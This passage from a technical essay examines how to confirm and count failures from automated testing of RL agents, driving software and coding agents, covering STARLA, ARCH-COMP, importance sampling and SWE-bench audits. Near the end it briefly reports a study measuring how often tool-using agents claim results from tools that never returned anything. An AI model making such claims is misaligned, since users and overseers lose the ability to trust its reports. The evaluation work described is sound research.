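Cavaleri and colleagues use "invalid" to mean unsolvable, whereas STARLA's definition of validity requires only that the states can occur. The third condition has a different purpose, which is to exclude tests that are too easy to reveal anything about the software, such as one in which the car starts at its destination.

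These rules are quick to apply and remove obvious mistakes, but a scenario can meet all four and still have no safe outcome. The second rule covers only cars in the same lane, so two cars in different lanes could start too close to a junction to avoid each other. The fourth covers the route but not the traffic on it.

*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts from failures found by DriveFuzz and uses language models to propose variations, such as different weather or a different position for another vehicle. These variations are meant to reproduce the same failure in several forms, so that developers can test whether a later version of the software has fixed it. Before running a variation, the tool checks that the file has the right format, that other road users are on the road and don't overlap the tested car, and that the planned route is feasible and still passes through the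 relevant place, which for a red-light failure must include a traffic light.

After each run, Cao and colleagues sort the result into one of four groups: invalid, no failure, a different failure, or a failure with the same root cause. The same type of violation is not enough for the last group, because two collisions can have quite different causes. They generated 360 variations, all correctly formatted. Ten failed because the simulator could not place a road user, and another ten hung. The simulator recorded a violation in 178 runs. The remaining 162 showed no failure, but 143 of those had incomplete records.

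Two reviewers then examined 180 of the variations, using video and other evidence. The simulator had recorded a violation in 94 of them, but the reviewers could confirm the original cause in only 65. Another 34 were partial or borderline cases. A tester who relied only on the recorded violations would have accepted many tests that did not clearly reproduce the original problem.

None of these checks determines whether the tested car could have avoided the failure. This hardly matters for many of the original failures, such as running a red light, which a car can normally avoid. It matters more for collisions, which occurred in 12 of the 30 failures that Cao and colleagues selected. In the study that Li and colleagues cite, other vehicles were responsible for about a third of DriveFuzz's accidents. If one of the original collisions was unavoidable, a faithful variation of it could pass every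 check and still produce a failure however much the developers improved the software.

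## What does the checking cost, and when should it be done?

Confirming a failure takes at least one simulator run. STARLA does most of these runs after the search ends, and its experiment gives some idea of the drawbacks of waiting.

### STARLA's experiment

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested two deep Q-network (DQN) agents, one for Cart-Pole and one for Mountain Car. A DQN uses a neural network to estimate the Q-value of each action. The researchers searched for failures of each agent 20 times, with at most ten generations per search, and compared the results with random testing.

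Both methods had the same budget, counted in executed episodes. The size of the budget depends on whether it includes the 1,500 ordinary runs in the starting population. These runs are free if another organisation supplies them with the agent, or cheap if they come from a simulator and the real test uses expensive hardware. A tester who has to produce them should count them. The table gives the averages for both cases:

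| Problem | Starting runs | Episodes executed | Failures found by STARLA | Failures found by random testing | STARLA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Free | 5,313 flagged + 128 mutated = 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 578 (32%) |
| Cart-Pole | Counted | 5,441 + 1,500 = 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 570 (25%) |
| Mountain Car | Free | 2,809 flagged + 139 mutated = 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 76 (19%) |
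| Mountain Car | Counted | 2,948 + 1,500 = 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 66 (11%) |

Counting the starting runs adds 1,500 random runs to both sides, so the lead barely changes in absolute terms but shrinks as a percentage.

The differences are statistically significant, with p-values far below 0.01, so luck in the search is unlikely to explain them. But all 20 searches for each problem tested the same agent, and a differently trained agent might give a different result. Zolfagharian and colleagues did try starting populations of 500, 1,050 and 3,000 runs, and STARLA found more failures than random testing each time.

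### How many flagged episodes failed

At most 45% of the flagged episodes executed in Cart-Pole (2,367 of 5,313) and at most 17% of those in Mountain Car (466 of 2,809) were confirmed failures. These are upper limits because the failure counts may include mutated episodes that failed during the search. If every mutated episode had failed, the shares would be 42% and 12%.

By comparison, 33% of random runs failed in Cart-Pole and 13% in Mountain Car. Flagged episodes were therefore somewhat more likely to fail than random runs in Cart-Pole, but about as likely in Mountain Car.

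Zolfagharian and colleagues do not say what happened to the other flagged episodes (at least 2,946 in Cart-Pole and 2,343 in Mountain Car). Re-execution should rarely discard an episode because of a mismatched action, so most of them presumably ran to the end without a failure. The paper somewhat obscures this by calling all 5,313 Cart-Pole episodes "functional-faulty" before anyone has run them.

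The number of new failures may be much smaller than 2,367. The two Cart-Pole totals, 2,861 and 2,367, differ by 494, which implies that about 494 of the 1,500 starting runs failed. Splicing can normally add new failures only through observation substitution, so most of the confirmed failures must either repeat one of those 494 runs or depend on substitution.

### Why an accurate classifier was a poor guide

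The random forest that predicts failures looks far better than these shares suggest. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained it on 70% of their recorded episodes and tested it on the rest. It was 97% accurate in Cart-Pole and 99% in Mountain Car. Calling every episode safe would have been about 65% and 80% accurate, so the forest had clearly learned to tell some failing episodes from safe ones.

Suppose the forest is equally accurate on failing and safe episodes. About 329 of 1,000 ordinary Cart-Pole episodes fail. The forest would flag 319 of these and 20 of the 671 safe episodes, so 94% of the flagged episodes would be failures. The same calculation for Mountain Car also gives about 94%.

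The forest may not explain the whole gap between 94% and the actual shares, because an episode could also enter the archive through its reward or certainty score. In Mountain Car, a car that wanders around the valley for 180 steps would reach the reward threshold of −180 without approaching the left border. The paper doesn't report how many episodes entered through each score, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the forest.

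But a search also tends to exploit a predictor's errors. Suppose the forest wrongly predicts a failure whenever an episode contains a combination of states found in one recorded episode in 1,000. The Cart-Pole test set had only about 630 episodes, so it might not contain one example. The search, however, keeps the episodes with the best scores and builds new ones from them, so one misjudged episode can have hundreds of descendants. This can happen with any imperfect predictor, because the highest of many scores are disproportionately overestimates.

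The forest predicts whether the listed states include a failing one. In a recorded run, this is the same as predicting whether the policy failed. But a spliced episode can end with the cart leaving the track even though the cart stays on the track during re-execution. A correct prediction about the listed states is then wrong about the policy. The forest's accuracy on recorded runs does not measure this error. Re-executing a few hundred spliced episodes and comparing the forest's predictions with the results would have been a better test.

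### When the search pays for itself

Search has costs besides running the simulator, such as scoring episodes and finding places to join them. It beats random testing only if these costs are lower than the cost of the runs it saves. Let F be the number of failures the search finds, B the number of episodes it executes, and r the proportion of random runs that fail. Random testing needs F/r runs to find as many failures, so the search saves F/r − B runs. If the search has an overhead of H seconds, it breaks even when one run takes

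c = H / (F/r − B) seconds

In Cart-Pole, random testing would need about 7,199 runs to find 2,367 failures, 1,758 more runs than STARLA used. STARLA's search took 89 minutes on average, so it saves time only if each run takes more than about 3 seconds. In Mountain Car, STARLA saved about 575 runs and its search took 65 minutes, so the break-even point is about 7 seconds per run.

These figures are rough. They include the whole search time as overhead, although some of that time goes to the mutated runs and perhaps the final re-execution, so the true break-even points may be lower. But they exclude tuning STARLA's thresholds, which Zolfagharian and colleagues say may take additional effort on more complex problems. Repeated failures are also weighted the same as new ones.

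Cart-Pole runs much faster than this. If each episode took 0.05 seconds, random testing would run about 107,000 episodes in 89 minutes and find about 35,000 failures. Zolfagharian and colleagues concede that random testing might do better in simple environments with fast simulations. They expect STARLA to be useful in complex environments with slow simulations, but their experiment doesn't test it there. They chose Cart-Pole and Mountain Car partly because the simulations are fast.

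If each run took 30 seconds, STARLA would need about 47 hours to find its 2,367 Cart-Pole failures, and random testing would need about 60 hours. The advantage would not grow much with a slower simulator, because STARLA saves only 24% of the runs in Cart-Pole and 16% in Mountain Car. If the tester has to produce the starting runs, the savings fall to 20% in Cart-Pole and 10% in Mountain Car.

Search can save far more simulations when failures are rare. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition between tools that look for inputs causing a simulated system to break a requirement. One requirement is that a car stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. Uniform random testing broke it in none of ten trials, each with up to 1,500 simulations. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the inputs, broke it in all ten, after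 an average of 31 simulations. But on an easier requirement about engine speed, random testing needed an average of 19 simulations and CRLFal needed 21.

Counting simulations alone can understate how long a tool takes to find a failure. Part-X, another tool in the competition, divides the space of inputs into regions and concentrates on those where failure looks likely. On one requirement it needed an average of 308 simulations to find a failure, against 472 for random testing, but simulation took up only 56% of its running time. If the same proportion held up to the first failure, Part-X took as long as about 546 simulations would have, longer than random testing. Ten trials are too few to settle which is faster, and the medians (112 simulations against 588) favour Part-X.

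### Checking before the end

A tester doesn't have to choose between running everything immediately and running everything at the end:

| Which episodes to run | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Every candidate, as soon as it appears | The search uses only real results | Every weak candidate costs a run |
| Predicted failures, as they appear | False alarms can improve the predictor | It misses failures that the predictor does not expect |
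| Candidates whose predicted result is close to the pass mark | A few runs are enough to label many tests | Confident mistakes go unnoticed |
| A random sample of flagged episodes | It shows roughly what share will fail | The other episodes remain unconfirmed |
| All flagged episodes, at the end | The search itself needs few runs | The search can follow wrong predictions for generations |

Some checks don't need a full run. GLLMPro, a tool in the 2026 competition, uses a language model to propose inputs and discards any that are malformed, repeated or outside the permitted range before simulating anything. For spliced episodes, a tester can simulate only the step at each join. An average Cart-Pole run lasts 124 steps, so checking one join in each of the 5,313 flagged episodes would take about as many steps as 43 ordinary runs. The check would probably reject nearly all the episodes, using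 less than 1% of the steps needed to simulate them in full. The simulator must be able to start from any stored state, which is easy in Cart-Pole but may be difficult in a detailed driving simulator.

Sampling takes almost as little time. If a tester runs 100 flagged episodes chosen at random and 45 fail, the confirmed share for the whole archive is probably between 35% and 55%. At 30 seconds per run, the sample takes 50 minutes, whereas running all 5,313 episodes takes 44 hours. Taking a small sample after each generation would be even more useful, since a falling share would suggest that the search has begun to exploit the predictor's errors. The tester could then retrain the predictor or stop the search.

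ARIsTEO checks predicted failures during the search. It learns a fast approximation of the system, searches the approximation for failures, and runs each one on the original system. If the original system doesn't fail, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the approximation and searches again.

The organisers of the 2021 competition re-ran many of the failures that the tools had reported, and *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) gives the results. On three related requirements for a car's speed, the organisers confirmed all 149 failures reported by ARIsTEO and 12 of the 172 reported by FalCAuN, which judges failures on a simplified version of the system that it has learned.

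This isn't a controlled comparison, because the tools differ in other ways. FalCAuN samples the system only at fixed intervals, and Ernst and colleagues attribute its unconfirmed results to this kind of simplification. They describe the results as near misses, which can still help engineers because they indicate a small safety margin.

Checking every predicted failure keeps false ones out of the results, but the search may still find no real ones. In 2026, for one of the same speed requirements, ARIsTEO found no failures in ten trials, while random testing found one in every trial, after an average of 251 simulations.

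Jodat and colleagues skip a run when the predictor's error could not change the verdict. Suppose a negative score means failure and the predictor is usually within 0.1 of the true score. A test with a predicted score of −0.4 can be skipped, but one with a predicted score of −0.05 must be run because its true score could be positive. This works well for learning general rules about failures, which is their purpose, but it is less suitable for reporting individual failures, because a skipped test's failure is only predicted. The error estimate also comes from earlier tests, so it may be too low for the unfamiliar tests that the search proposes next.

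### Failures that come and go

One rerun is enough only if the simulator behaves the same way each time. Driving simulators often vary between runs, even with a fixed seed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* names physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (several processes running at once) as causes.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) distinguishes randomness in an algorithm from variation in the infrastructure that runs the test. A seed controls only the randomness in the algorithm.

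Engineers call a test flaky if its result changes between identical runs. Estimates of how common flaky tests are vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found a third of the driving scenarios they ran in the CARLA simulator to be potentially flaky.

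A single rerun has a 30% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 70% of runs. Three independent runs have a 97% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.3³), but a tester who required all three runs to fail would keep it only 34% of the time. Accepting a failure that occurs at least once in three runs is therefore a sensible rule for finding failures. It also admits some rare ones, since a failure that occurs in only 5% of runs has a 14% chance of being accepted, so the tester should report how often each failure occurred.

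Checking takes fewer runs if the tester stops at the first failure. An episode that fails 70% of the time then needs an average of 1.39 runs, but one that never fails needs all three. If 2,367 of STARLA's flagged Cart-Pole episodes always failed and the other 2,946 never did, this rule would require about 11,200 runs, roughly twice the number needed to run each episode once.

Some testers discard flaky tests, as the 2022 study of self-driving cars did. This makes the remaining results easier to reproduce, but it may remove near-crashes, where a small variation is enough to change the outcome. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) discusses running each test in two simulators and trusting the results more when they agree. That roughly doubles the number of runs, and a failure that occurs in only one simulator could still be real.

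### Independent re-execution

A tool's own check may share the tool's mistakes. Before 2021, the ARCH competition relied on the success rates that participants reported. In 2021, the organisers also collected the inputs behind many of the reported failures and ran them on reference models. They checked that each input was within the permitted range and broke the requirement.

The reruns exposed wrongly copied requirements, reporting errors and differences in numerical calculation. The organisers had to allow for small numerical differences in their check. For the requirement that a car stay below 120, they accepted a reported failure if the car came within 1.2 of the limit, so a car that reached only 119 could count as having broken it.

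In 2021, Ernst and colleagues marked the results that they could not confirm by independent re-execution but kept them in the report. By 2026, the main results tables gave the confirmed success rate beside the reported one, though the organisers still could not check every model. A competition for software verification tools was stricter. In 2021 it stopped counting unconfirmed results wherever it used validation, according to *Software Verification 10th Comparative Evaluation SV COMP 2021* (2021).

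The stricter rule encourages participants to submit reproducible results, but it depends on the checker being right. In 2021 the ARCH checker initially rejected correct results because it had inherited the wrong time limits and input settings for one requirement. In 2026 it rejected inputs from the tools ARIsTEO and ATheNA because the throttle angle was exactly 61.2 degrees and the rules required it to be lower. Khandait and colleagues found that the original angles were all below 61.2, but the file format had rounded them up. It therefore seems better to store test inputs at full precision and to list unconfirmed failures separately until the cause of the mismatch is known.

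## How do unexecutable episodes distort a failure rate?

Suppose a search flags 1,000 episodes as likely failures, and the tester checks all of them strictly, without giving the policy any substituted observations. It turns out that 350 are invalid and 250 are valid but inconsistent. The policy can run the remaining 400. It passes 160 of them and fails 240, and 60 of those failures come from unsolvable scenarios. The tester could now report at least four different failure rates:

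| Numerator | Denominator | "Failure rate" |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 flagged episodes | 1,000 flagged episodes | 100% |
| 240 confirmed failures | 1,000 flagged episodes | 24% |
| 240 confirmed failures | 400 executable episodes | 60% |
| 180 confirmed failures in solvable scenarios | 1,000 flagged episodes | 18% |

The 100% figure is only the search's prediction. The 24% figure is the share of proposed episodes confirmed as failures, which helps with planning because the tester needs about four runs per confirmed failure. But this share depends heavily on the generator. If the search had generated another 1,000 unexecutable episodes, it would have fallen to 12% with no change in the policy.

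The 60% figure doesn't change with extra unexecutable episodes, but it applies only to the executable episodes that this search flagged. The 18% figure excludes the 60 unsolvable scenarios from the numerator but not the denominator. Excluding them from both, and counting only executable episodes, gives 180 out of 340, or 53%.

### Why none of these is the rate in use

The number of failures found, the share of proposed episodes that fail, and the rate at which the policy would fail in use are separate quantities. Running the search twice as long might find 480 failures instead of 240, but the policy would be no worse. The rate in use depends on how often the policy meets each situation, which these counts don't include. The search is also designed to pick bad situations, so even the checked figures are likely to be far too high.

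In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to make occasional hostile manoeuvres around an automated car. On a two-lane highway, the car crashed in about 3.2 of every 1,000 episodes, each 400 metres long. In simulated traffic based on ordinary driving, it crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million. The first rate is about 20,000 times the second, even though the simulator ran every episode.

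### A generator with no real failures

The confirmed share can also be zero. In *Exploring Realistic Program Behavior*, Gross, Fraser and Zeller (2012) tested five Java programs for 15 minutes each with Randoop, a tool that calls a program's methods in random combinations. Randoop reported 181 failures, and the researchers judged all of them false because no user could cause them by using the program. *Search-Based System Testing* (2012), the published version of the study, gives the same figure.

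An address-book program accounted for 112 of the failures, all with the same cause. The tests created two address books and tried to use a category from one in the other, but the real program creates only one. Java allows these calls, but the program never makes them, so each failure resembles a valid but inconsistent episode.

The counts for the five programs add up to 181 failures with 25 distinct causes. The printed total for one type of cause is 20, although the rows add up to 21, but this error doesn't affect the result. The strength of the evidence depends more on the 25 causes than on the 181 failures, because 112 repeats of one mistake provide little more evidence than a single instance. If we treat the causes as a random sample, finding no real ones among 25 is compatible with a true share of up to about 11%. Using all 181 failures would give a misleadingly low limit of 1.6%.

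Generating the tests took 75 minutes, but judging the failures took three to four minutes each, or 9 to 12 hours in all. Gross and colleagues also tested the programs with their own tool, EXSYST, which clicks and types in a program's windows as a user would. It found six real errors, such as a crash when the user presses "Apply" in the address book with no contact selected. If nobody had checked the reports, Randoop would have appeared to find more errors than EXSYST, because its reports had 25 causes.

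### Weighting episodes by their probability in use

Importance sampling can recover the rate in use from deliberately difficult tests. Let P(e) be the probability of episode e in use, and q(e) the probability that the generator proposes it. Let F(e) be 1 if the episode fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate in use is

μ = Σ P(e) F(e)

where the sum covers all possible episodes. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(e) gives

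μ = Σ q(e) × [P(e) / q(e)] × F(e)

This is the average of [P(e) / q(e)] × F(e) over the episodes that the generator proposes. The tester can therefore estimate μ from N independent proposals:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(eᵢ) F(eᵢ), with w(e) = P(e) / q(e)

The weight w(e) corrects for the generator proposing an episode more or less often than it would happen in use. If the generator proposes a crash 500 times as often, the crash has a weight of 1/500. The method works only if the generator has some chance of proposing every failure that could happen in use.

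An unexecutable episode has P(e) = 0, so its weight is zero and it adds nothing to the sum, but it still counts towards N. If the 240 confirmed failures have an average weight of 1/500, the estimated rate is 240 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.00048, or about one failure in 2,100 episodes. A tester who divided by the 400 executable episodes without changing the weights would get 0.0012, which is 2.5 times too high. Discarding the unexecutable episodes makes each executable one 2.5 times as likely among those left, so the weights must be divided by 2.5. With either correct method, the 1,000 runs give about as precise an estimate as 400 runs from a generator that proposed only the executable episodes.

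The 60 failures in unsolvable scenarios belong in this estimate, because people will suffer those crashes too. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) argue against even trying to exclude crashes for which the car is blameless, since assigning fault is subjective and the rules for doing so can contradict each other. A tester who can identify the unsolvable scenarios could report both the full rate and the avoidable part, which is 0.00036 if the unsolvable scenarios have typical weights.

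Feng and colleagues could calculate the weights because they knew the probability of each manoeuvre in both ordinary and hostile traffic. Their weighted crash rates matched those from ordinary traffic to within the precision of the experiment. Reaching the same precision took about 91,000 episodes of hostile traffic, compared with about 190 million of ordinary traffic. The match is good evidence for the method, but it isn't exact. At the reported rate, their 234 million episodes of ordinary traffic would have contained only about 37 crashes, so the crash rate used for comparison is uncertain by about a third.

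### Choosing a generator that gives stable weights

The ideal generator would propose only failures, each in proportion to its probability in use:

q*(e) = P(e) F(e) / μ

Every weight would then equal μ, so a single run would give the exact answer. Unfortunately, building this generator requires knowing μ already. O'Kelly and colleagues approximate it with the cross-entropy method, which repeats three steps:

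1. Draw traffic scenarios from the current generator and record how close the tested car comes to a collision in each.
2. Set a temporary danger threshold that usually 1% to 20% of the scenarios meet, but never one stricter than the real threshold.
3. Adjust the generator to propose more scenarios like these, taking account of their probability in ordinary traffic.

This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary random sampling. But the weights are only as accurate as the estimate of P(e). O'Kelly and colleagues learned their estimate from videos of highway traffic, and they stress that the rate is meaningful only if one can estimate how other drivers normally behave.

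A generator can also produce plenty of failures and still give a poor estimate. Suppose one type of crash happens once in 1,000 episodes in use, but the generator proposes it only once in a million. In 1,000 runs, the tester will almost certainly not see it, and the estimate will be too low by 0.1 percentage points. If it does appear, it has a weight of 1,000, which on its own raises the estimated failure rate to 100%. Feng and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when one way of training the hostile vehicles raised the raw crash rate but made the weighted estimate too low.

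Weights become less stable in long episodes because each weight is calculated by multiplying together one factor per step. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, study this problem in language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If two models' probabilities differ by 10% in the same direction at each of 100 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 14,000. For driving and similar systems, Delecki and colleagues reduce the problem by letting the generator's choices depend on the current state.

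Yang and colleagues create their generator by altering a copy of the tested model so that it fails more often, while penalising changes that move it too far from the original. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 128 samples from a modified GPT-2 usually gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. 128 ordinary samples would almost certainly contain no such event. They tested only small models, with up to about 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates takes so many samples.

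### When the generator's probabilities are unknown

A tester can't practically calculate q(e) for a genetic algorithm such as STARLA's. For a spliced episode, the tester would have to add up the probabilities of every combination of parent pair, cut point and sequence of earlier generations that could have produced it. The episodes also aren't independent draws, since hundreds may descend from one parent.

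Knowing q(e) wouldn't fully solve the problem, because weighting can't make up for failures that the generator can't propose. Crossover mostly reuses recorded starting states, so the search is very unlikely to propose a failure from any other start.

The tester can still use the search to find dangerous regions and then sample from a simpler generator. For example, half of the new tests could use ordinary starting states and the other half could use starts near known failures. Let p(s) be the probability density of start s in use and g(s) its density among the starts near known failures. If the simulator and the policy then run normally, the weight depends only on the start:

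w(s) = p(s) / [0.5 p(s) + 0.5 g(s)]

This cannot exceed 2, so no single failure can dominate the estimate. The half with ordinary starts also covers failures that the search missed, although finding rare ones may take many runs.

Running the policy in ordinary conditions avoids weights but can take far longer. By the error formula in O'Kelly and colleagues' paper, estimating a failure rate of 0.00048 with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 208,000 runs. Even showing with reasonable confidence that a failure rate is below some value ε requires at least 1/ε episodes, according to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). Reaching 95% confidence takes about 3/ε episodes with no failures.

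### Correcting a count with a random audit

Suppose the tester checks only a random sample of 100 flagged episodes and confirms 24 failures. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the confirmed share is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n) = 0.24 ± 1.96 √(0.24 × 0.76 / 100) ≈ 0.24 ± 0.08

So the archive probably contains between 160 and 320 confirmed failures. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus three percentage points would take a sample of about 440 of the 1,000 episodes, even after correcting for the archive's limited size.

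This corrects the count but not the rate in use, because the search chose the archive. To estimate the rate in use, the tester can audit ordinary runs instead. Suppose a cheap classifier flags 500 of 100,000 ordinary runs as failures. The tester checks 100 of the flagged runs and finds 60 real failures, then checks 1,000 of the other 99,500 and finds two. The estimated total is

500 × 0.60 + 99,500 × 0.002 = 300 + 199 = 499

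The failure rate is therefore about 0.5%. Checking only the flagged runs would have given 0.3%. The estimate for the unflagged runs is very uncertain, because two failures in a sample of 1,000 are compatible with anywhere from about 24 to 720 failures among all 99,500. It would make sense to do most of any further checking on the unflagged runs.

### The audits of SWE-bench

These calculations require a random sample, but auditors often look first at the cases they find most suspicious. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such an audit. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems. For each problem, a language model reads a description and changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers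 reviewed each one.

The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one test requires a function called get_annotation, which isn't in the problem description. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include. The other seven had miscellaneous flaws. OpenAI says that at least 59.4% of the audited problems have tests that reject correct solutions. The breakdown clearly supports this for 75 problems (54%), but the flaws in the other seven are described too vaguely to tell.

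The 59.4% figure covers only problems that OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4% of the full benchmark would be flawed. Even that share could greatly distort a strong model's failure rate. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures. If that model had failed all 82 flawed problems, they would account for about 86% of its failures.

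The real proportion is probably lower, because models sometimes pass flawed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a detail that the model recalled from the software's release notes. The flawed tests may therefore favour models that have seen the answer over those that work only from the description.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the company recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A researcher, using investigations by AI agents, judged 200 of these to be broken. Human engineers reviewed the same 286 tasks and found 249 broken. The broken share of the benchmark is therefore 27% or 34%, depending on the reviewers. A confidence interval for sampling error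 would not account for this disagreement. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If a tenth of those were broken, the share would rise by about six percentage points.

Broken tasks don't always raise the failure rate. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these probably had tests that accept incomplete fixes, which the engineers identified as the main flaw in 9.4% of the tasks.

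### Decisions based on unchecked failures

Suppose a second search flags 400 episodes, of which 320 are confirmed failures. The original search looks better before the episodes are checked because it flagged 2.5 times as many, but the second search found a third more confirmed failures. Jodat and colleagues warn that testers who don't recognise spurious failures can place unwarranted confidence in a strategy that finds many failures but reveals little about the system's main functions.

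The same archive is also a poor basis for comparing an old policy with a new one. After retraining, the policy will choose different actions, so many of the 240 confirmed failures will become inconsistent with it. If only 40 still pass the check, the new policy might appear six times safer, even if it fails just as often in other ways. Running both policies from the same starting states would at least show whether the new policy fails differently from those states, but finding failures elsewhere would require a new search.

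Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest retraining an agent on some of the failing episodes that STARLA generates. This could make the agent worse if those episodes include impossible steps. In the spliced Cart-Pole episode from earlier, a push at position 0.300 appears to carry the cart straight to 2.100. Q-learning estimates the value of a push from the reward it earns plus the estimated value of the next state. Once the agent learns that the cart at 2.100 is about to leave the track, the false step makes the push at 0.300 look equally bad. The agent's estimate of the points still to come after that push would be about 21 instead of roughly 120, so it might start avoiding a safe action. It would be safer to train on the recorded runs, or on what the simulator did during re-execution.

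False failures can also distort explanations. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to produce rules for when the agent fails, such as when two abstract states are present and a third is absent. The rules had a median precision of 98.75% in Cart-Pole and 96.25% in Mountain Car. But the failing examples came from STARLA and the passing examples from ordinary runs. If the trees used the listed states, they could partly have learned to recognise spliced episodes, since splicing can combine states that never occur together in a real run. A better test would have used flagged episodes that passed re-execution as the passing examples.

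At least one rule makes physical sense. It describes a cart near the right-hand edge with its pole leaning right, so the trees probably didn't learn only the effects of splicing. However, half of the examples were failures, which makes the rules look more useful than they would be for a safer system. In Cart-Pole, the median precision and recall imply that the rules wrongly flagged about 1.3% of safe episodes. If only one episode in 1,000 were a failure and these error rates stayed the same, just 7% of the rules' alarms would be correct. This matters because Zolfagharian and colleagues propose using the rules to monitor agents during operation.

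### When the filter is too strict

A strict filter can make the opposite mistake and remove real failures, for instance because of rounding errors or randomness in the simulator. The example has so far assumed that all 600 rejected episodes were unexecutable. Suppose the tester re-examines a random sample of 100 of them and finds five real failures. The filter has then probably removed about 30 real failures (95% interval roughly 13 to 67), which raises the estimated total from 240 to 270.

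Wrongly removing real failures may change the estimated failure rate in use by much more or much less than their number suggests. The 240 confirmed failures have an average weight of 1/500, so their weights add up to 0.48. Suppose the filter wrongly removed ten others, each with a weight of 0.02 because they begin in fairly ordinary situations. It would have lost only 4% of the failures but 29% of the failure rate. When re-examining rejected episodes, the tester should therefore oversample those that resemble ordinary use and correct the estimate for the oversampling.

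## What changes when a learned model plays the environment?

Most of the simulators discussed so far compute each state from written rules. If a spliced episode moves a cart from 0.300 to 2.100 in one step, a tester can find the error by checking that step against Cart-Pole's equations. But no such equations exist for a customer's replies, and few people want to write rules for every office app. Testers therefore use a language model to simulate customers and apps, or train a video model to simulate the physical world.

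When a learned model plays the environment, the formula for P(e) uses the model's estimated transition probabilities, T̂, in place of the true ones, T. An episode can be possible at every step under T̂ but contain a step that is impossible under T. Re-executing the episode won't reveal this, because it uses T̂ again, and the same random key may reproduce the impossible step exactly. Even if a learned model gets only 1% of steps wrong, independently of one another, about 40% of 50-step runs contain at least one wrong step. To find these errors, the tester has to compare the learned model with something outside it.

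### Tools that a language model imitates

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as functions that send an email or change a calendar. ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues presented in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023), used a language model to make up the tools' responses, so testers could try dangerous tasks safely. People then judged which failures would have been real.

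A more direct check is to give the real tool the same request and compare the results. *MCP-Persona* (2026) did this for 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, using 25 successful and 25 failed interactions. The real and imitated tools started from the same state. An imitation based only on the tools' documentation matched the real ones with an F1 score of 53.3%, where F1 combines precision and recall and 100% is perfect. If each interaction counts once and a success is the positive case, an imitation that accepted every request would have scored 67%.

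The imitation's main error was rejecting valid but complex requests under rules that the real tools don't have. Suppose an agent sends a correct request to book a meeting, the imitated calendar returns an error, and the agent gives up. The episode is consistent, because the agent chose every action, and it ends in failure, but the real calendar would have accepted the booking. The imitation also returned generic error messages, while the real server gives specific codes that could help an agent recover. *MCP-Persona* reduces both problems by recording how the real tools behave and writing code that reproduces that behavior.

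*EnvSimBench* (2026) cuts recorded runs into single steps and asks seven language models to predict each tool's output and the state that follows. This applies the step-by-step comparison described earlier to the simulator itself, which can locate errors but doesn't measure how they affect an agent. Measuring that requires the same agent to do the same tasks with real and simulated tools. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) includes such a trial, in which four models attempt 80 tasks each way. It compares how often agents claim a result from a tool that never returned anything. It treats the two rates as equivalent if they differ by less than 10 percentage points, which is a wide margin for a rare failure.

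### Customers who make the task impossible

*τ²-Bench* (2025) tests customer-service agents. The tools and databases are ordinary code, but a language model plays the customer, following written instructions. Two annotators reviewed each conversation in a sample where GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. They called a customer's error critical if it made the task impossible, for example by contradicting the customer's own goal.

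The published error rates are shares of conversations, so they understate how much these errors matter among failures. Dividing them by GPT-4.1's usual failure rate in each domain gives a rough upper limit on the share of its failures that the customer caused:

| Domain | Conversations with a critical customer error | Agent's failure rate | Largest share of failures due to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
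| Airline | 13 of 100 (13%) | 44% | 30% |
| Retail | 6 of 50 (12%) | 26% | 46% |
| Telecom | 3 of 50 (6%) | 66% | 9% |

These are upper limits because the agent might have failed some of the tasks anyway, and they assume that the sampled conversations failed at the usual rate. Still, simulated customers may have caused nearly half of the retail failures. The telecom customer makes fewer errors, probably because it acts on a mock phone with coded functions, such as switching off airplane mode, and has less to invent. (One caption says that there were no critical errors in telecom, but the table beneath it lists three.)

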